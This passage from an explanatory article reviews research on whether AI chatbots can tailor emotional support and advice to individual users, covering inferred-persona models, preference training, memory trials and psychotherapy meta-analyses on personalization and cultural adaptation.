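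A chatbot can also give conditional advice without waiting for answers. It could tell the woman who asked whether to stay in the house, "If you feel safe, can pay the bills for now and don't need the marriage for your visa, you can probably take your time. If any of those isn't true, tell me which one, because it may need attention this week. Please don't take the children abroad before getting legal advice."

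## Can tailoring be achieved, and does it help?

With a conditional answer like this, the woman has to work out which part applies to her. Researchers have tried to make chatbots do more of this by inferring what a person is like, remembering earlier conversations and asking for missing facts. Most of their methods raise test scores, but it is often unclear from the scores whether a reply suits the person or is simply better written. Whether tailored support improves people's lives is a separate question, and the most extensive evidence on it comes from psychotherapy.

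### Inferring facts from the conversation

*PAL* (Cheng, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) describes a small chatbot that infers facts about the support seeker as they talk. The researchers trained a model on conversations between crowdworkers who each played a character described in a few sentences. The model uses a seeker's messages to generate sentences such as "I'm studying to be a pharmacist." Other crowdworkers checked 100 samples and judged that 87.3 percent were reasonable, 8 percent contradicted the conversation, and 4 percent had no basis in it.

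The chatbot, also called PAL, then favors words that these facts make more likely:

final probability ∝ P(word | conversation, facts) × [P(word | conversation, facts) / P(word | conversation)]^α

The fraction is the same ratio the likelihood measure uses. The exponent α is 0.75 when PAL gives a suggestion or information and 0 when it asks a question or reflects a feeling, so the facts have extra influence on its advice. Suppose two words are equally likely given the facts, but the facts make the first word four times as likely as it would be without them and don't affect the second. The formula then makes the first word 4^0.75, or about 2.8, times as likely as the second.

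Crowdworkers tested PAL by playing support seekers in set scenarios and comparing pairs of chatbots. When PAL was compared with a similar chatbot that lacked the inferred facts, they preferred PAL in 52 percent of comparisons and the other chatbot in 16 percent, with the rest tied. PAL had a clear lead for its suggestions (54 to 32 percent) but none for identifying the problem (42 to 44 percent).

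These raters could notice a reply that clashed with their scenario, so the result is some evidence of fit, though the scenario was not their real situation. Under the formula, a reply also scores as well for repeating a detail as for using it. In one published example, a man has cheated on his girlfriend, and her mother is now pursuing him for sex. PAL suggests that he tell the mother he feels ashamed. This advice is specific to him, but following it would mean going back to the person who is pursuing him.

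### Training on first and second drafts

Before they built *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, tried to train tailoring into the model itself. They first taught small open models basic support skills using ESConv, and then repeated this cycle:

1. The model answers a message from an existing supportive conversation.
2. It summarizes the user's personality, situation and emotions from the conversation so far.
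3. It rewrites its answer in light of the summary.
4. Training makes the rewritten answer more likely and the first answer less likely, a technique called direct preference optimization.
5. The updated model produces new pairs for the next round.

The aim is a model that gives the second kind of answer straight away. Fifty undergraduates each rated conversations of at least eight turns, and four graduate students had longer conversations and chose the better of two replies at every turn. Both groups favored the models trained on these pairs over the version with only basic training. The undergraduates noticed the largest improvements in how engaging, helpful and informative the replies were.

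These judges took part in the conversations, which gives them an advantage over outside readers. Ye and colleagues also compared the two drafts and found that the rewritten answers were more relevant to what the user had said earlier. But an answer can become more relevant just by repeating details, and a second draft may improve on the first for reasons unrelated to the user. The researchers could test this by having the model rewrite its answers using a summary of a different user. If judges liked the resulting model just as much, the improvement would have come from redrafting.

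### Learning from a long history

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, used records of real conversations between people and AI. A language model inferred each user's personality from facts and events in their history, then wrote new messages in which that user sought support. Another model judged the replies during training. It wrote fresh criteria for each user, then scored how well the reply understood the user (u), how well its style suited them (e) and how supportive they would find it (s). With each score between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward was their harmonic mean:

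reward = 3 / (1/u + 1/e + 1/s)

A reply that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54, so warmth can't easily make up for misunderstanding someone.

The table shows average scores out of 5 for users whose personality types were absent from the training data.

| Version of the model | Judge used in training | Second AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.64 | 2.82 |
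| Original, with a summary of the user's memories | 3.58 | 2.71 |
| Original, with three relevant memories | 3.52 | 2.78 |
| Trained to be empathetic in general | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Trained with criteria for each user | 4.44 | 3.38 |

Training with individual criteria raised scores by about 20 percent. But general empathy training achieved half of that gain by the first judge's scores and about 70 percent of it by the second's. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from support that would be better for anybody, which favors the view that good general support helps a lot even without tailoring.

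Zheng and colleagues also tested a version of their trained model with users' memories removed or swapped. The model scored 4.34 with the user's own memories, 4.20 with no memories and 3.47 with another user's memories. Its replies clearly depended on the memories, but the right ones raised the score by only 0.14 points, while the wrong ones lowered it by 0.73. At those rates, the model would do better on average without memories if more than about 16 percent of conversations used the wrong ones. A real chatbot is more likely to remember a job the user has since left than to confuse two people completely, so its errors would probably do less harm. The result still supports caution about tailoring replies based on doubtful information.

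The test can't measure how much the advice itself changed, because the researchers didn't mask details that the replies repeated. They also didn't have people judge the replies.

Support can also adapt to the stage of a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria that change at every turn, so training might reward reassurance at first and practical help later. On *EMPA*, the test built around simulated users' needs, the method raised the best earlier score from 28.1 to 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but only from 25.4 to 38.4 with GPT-5.5. The two gains differ so much that neither is a reliable guide to what a person would notice.

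### Remembering and asking

Memory across conversations is simpler to build. After each conversation, a model summarizes what the user said and what advice they received, and the software adds the summary to the chatbot's instructions for the next one. If Martin says on Monday that his wife doesn't know about his job, the chatbot can use that information on Thursday to avoid telling him to turn to her for support.

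In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long trial with 2,028 UK adults. They randomly assigned about half to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them, and the rest to one that started afresh every day. Participants rated how well the chatbot seemed to remember them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it, but the two groups found their chatbots about equally likeable, engaging and helpful.

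Users judged conversations about topics they had chosen, so they could have noticed if the responses fit them better. The result agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that giving a chatbot memories didn't by itself raise scores. The chatbot also has to recognize which remembered fact matters and change its advice accordingly.

The trial also shows that people can mistake warmth for memory, so their reports of whether support feels personal may be unreliable. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer version rated how well it remembered them 13.2 points higher than those with a colder version did.

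Asking a question is the most direct way to get a missing fact. Cheng and colleagues argue that a supporter should make suggestions when they know enough about the seeker and ask questions when they don't. PAL chose the same type of response, such as a question or suggestion, as the human supporter 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for the similar chatbot without inferred facts. Those figures cover all types of response, so they don't show whether PAL asked useful questions.

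A better test would leave one decisive fact out of the opening message and have a simulated user reveal it only if asked. For Martin, that fact would be that his wife doesn't know he lost his job. Researchers could count how often a chatbot asks before it advises, and check whether the answer changes its advice. This would measure fit directly and wouldn't require the simulated user to have realistic feelings.

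### Tailored psychological treatment

The effect of tailored help on people's lives is easier to study in therapy, where researchers have measured thousands of patients' symptoms before and after treatment.

*Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions* (Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2023) reviews 17 randomized trials and pools nine of them, with 5,134 participants. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* pools trials in which some people chose their treatment or received the one they preferred. *Choosing between Internet-based psychodynamic versus cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* quotes an earlier analysis of the same question by Swift and colleagues. *No implementation without cultural adaptation* cites an analysis of 21 studies that compared culturally adapted therapy with unadapted therapy.

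The table shows each effect in standard deviations (d) and as the chance that a randomly chosen person in the tailored group does better than one in the comparison group, again assuming a bell curve. If tailoring made no difference, this chance would be 50 percent.

| Comparison | d | Chance of a better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized or standard treatment | 0.22 | 56% |
| The same, without trials at high risk of bias | 0.14 | 54% |
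| Preferred treatment or not, depression only | 0.17 | 55% |
| Preferred treatment or not, earlier analysis | 0.31 | 59% |
| Culturally adapted or unadapted therapy | 0.32 | 59% |

All five favor tailoring, but the effects are small. For comparison, Nye and colleagues cite an effect of 0.61 for psychological therapy against usual care, from an analysis whose overall estimate fell to 0.31 after a correction for unpublished studies. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* found a difference of 0.17 between depression therapies that researchers expected to work better and those they expected to work worse. Including unpublished trials reduced the difference to 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Personalization therefore seems to matter about as much as the choice between established therapies, which common-factors theorists consider minor.

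In the 17 trials that Nye and colleagues reviewed, personalization usually meant more than mentioning a patient's circumstances. Ten trials adjusted the treatment itself, for example by choosing CBT modules to suit a patient's symptoms, and seven matched patients to one of several treatments. According to *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents*, which summarizes the review, eight of the 14 trials that compared personalized with standard treatment favored the personalized version. Only one of the 17 trials had a low risk of bias.

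Studies without random assignment have reported much larger benefits. In one that Nye and colleagues describe, an algorithm was trained on past records to predict whether a patient would do better with CBT or counselling. Among patients who happened to receive the therapy it would have recommended, 62.5 percent improved reliably, compared with 41.7 percent of the others. That gap is promising, but the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their recovery.

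The comparison group matters just as much. Personalized treatment had an effect size of 0.89 against waiting lists and other minimal controls, four times its advantage over standard treatment. Most of the larger effect presumably comes from receiving any treatment. A trial that compares a personalized chatbot with no chatbot likewise cannot separate the benefit of personalization from the benefit of having a chatbot.

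Some evidence comes from outside therapy. *Can social support be improved in people with a severe mental illness?* reports an effect of 0.35 on social support for personalized programs and 0.09 for general ones. These programs are closer to everyday support than CBT is, but only two studies tested personalized programs, and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Letting people choose

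Preferences are easy to find out, and the clearest benefit of respecting them may be that people stay in treatment. In Swift and colleagues' analysis, people who got their preferred treatment had 0.59 times the odds of dropping out compared with people who didn't. If the dropout rate were 30 percent without the preferred treatment, it would be about 20 percent with it.

*Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome*, a national survey in England and Wales, found that most patients wanted at least one part of their therapy to match their preferences. Those whose preferences went unmet were less likely to say that treatment had helped, but people disappointed for another reason might also remember being denied a choice.

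Even the randomized trials can't show that people know which treatment suits them, because getting what they asked for may make them more hopeful and being refused it may put them off. Either way, it makes sense for a chatbot to ask whether someone wants advice or just wants to talk, since answering takes little time and reveals little. But the chatbot also needs facts about the person's situation. Martin might prefer to talk about his CV and still need to deal with the secret that stops him from sending it.

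### Adapting to culture

*No implementation without cultural adaptation* also cites larger effects, of 0.45 and 0.46, from analyses of 76 and 65 studies. But *A two-way street* cautions that many such estimates combine studies that compare adapted therapy with unadapted therapy, usual care or waiting lists. It also criticizes the small samples and the questionnaires not validated across cultures. The 0.32 in the table is therefore a better guide to what adaptation adds.

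Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions*, tried to reconcile 11 earlier meta-analyses. They combined 78 studies with 13,998 participants, 95 percent of whom were not European American. Direct comparisons again favored adapted treatments over unadapted versions of the same treatments.

It is less clear whether more adaptation is better. In the analysis of 65 studies, the treatments with the most adaptations worked best. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders* found a similar pattern for self-help programs, which resemble a chatbot more than weekly therapy does, though it had too few studies to tell which changes mattered. But *Cultural challenges for adapting behavioral intervention frameworks*, an overview of 24 meta-analyses, found that adaptation helped on average and that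 the amount of adaptation had no clear effect.

None of this research supports guessing a person's wishes from the group they belong to. Researchers who adapt a treatment can consult the community and test the result, but a chatbot that assumes a user has a close family because of their surname has done neither.

### What a small average can hide

An average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations could mean that everybody gains a little. It could also mean that one person in ten gains 1.4, a huge improvement, and the other nine gain nothing. One would expect the second pattern if standard help already suits most people and tailoring matters for those with unusual circumstances.

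Both possibilities produce the same average but different spreads. A uniform gain leaves the variance of outcomes unchanged. If only one person in ten gains 1.4, and the gains are unrelated to how people would otherwise have done, the variance rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.4², or about 18 percent of its original value. Researchers could look for such an increase in trials of personalized treatment. Nye and colleagues cite an analysis of therapy for depression in which outcomes had 9 percent more variance in treated groups than in control groups. This suggests that people respond differently to therapy, but not that tailoring would help those who respond poorly.

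*A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* describes a meta-analysis of 154 studies in which matching clients with therapists of the same race made little difference to treatment outcomes overall but had larger effects in studies of Black participants. A service that looked only at the overall result might stop offering a match to the people most likely to benefit from it. Requiring a Black therapist for every Black client would be a stereotyped response to the same evidence. Asking each client whether they want a match would avoid both mistakes.

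Small average effects therefore support giving most people good general help, though the counselling view could still be right about a minority.

### Trials of AI support

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot adapts its tone and suggestions to a user's mood, goals and behavior. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or to join a waiting list. By the end, app users reported more positive feelings than students on the waiting list (effect size 0.33), and their loneliness had fallen faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

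These are useful benefits for an app that students used for perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week. But the trial can't show that tailoring produced them, because the other students got no app. A fixed program of the same activities, such as writing down three good things or complimenting a friend, might have done as well. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares.

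Kirk and colleagues' trial better separates the effects of a chatbot's memory from those of its manner. Participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the chatbot's memory and how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how much it showed personality and emotion, disclosed things about itself and expressed interest in the user. They controlled relationship-seeking with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity.

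People found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. They also felt 10.3 points better understood and were in a slightly better mood after each conversation. But after a month, the estimated effect on their emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm.

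The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, and people who used them felt sadder when each week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

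Relationship-seeking describes an AI's manner, so these results don't count against tailored advice. They count more against the idea that most of the benefit of support comes from feeling understood. They also show that a rating taken right after a conversation can reveal little about the following month. However, the participants were ordinary adults, and many may have had no serious trouble to recover from.

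Participants who discussed emotional and personal subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated UK policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The first group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations probably didn't harm them and may just have been less useful than the policy debates.

Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health either. This favors the view that general support is enough, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit limited to emotional conversations. It had nearly 1,000 people in each group, more than the roughly 800 needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, the more cautious estimate for personalized therapy. However, half of them were discussing policy, where a chatbot has little use for personal details. If memory helped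 only in the emotional conversations, an effect of 0.14 there would shrink to 0.07 in the overall comparison.

Neither trial compared advice based on a person's circumstances with equally good general advice. A trial that did so would give both groups the same chatbot, with the same warmth and about the same length of conversation. The chatbot would ask both groups similar questions about relevant circumstances, but it would use the answers to advise only one group and give the other the best general advice for the problem. Researchers would need to follow people for months and record both mood and practical results, such as whether they had missed a deadline for benefits or lost their home. In the UK trial of personal advice, people followed a chatbot's advice slightly more often when it had their information, so good and bad advice might both have larger effects in the tailored group.

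The choice of participants would matter most. Suppose tailoring helps one person in ten by half a standard deviation and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial of people in general would need about 6,300 in each group to detect it. If counsellors first identified people whom the usual advice doesn't suit, such as the woman whose visa depends on her marriage, a trial with about 63 in each group would have the same chance of detecting the benefit.
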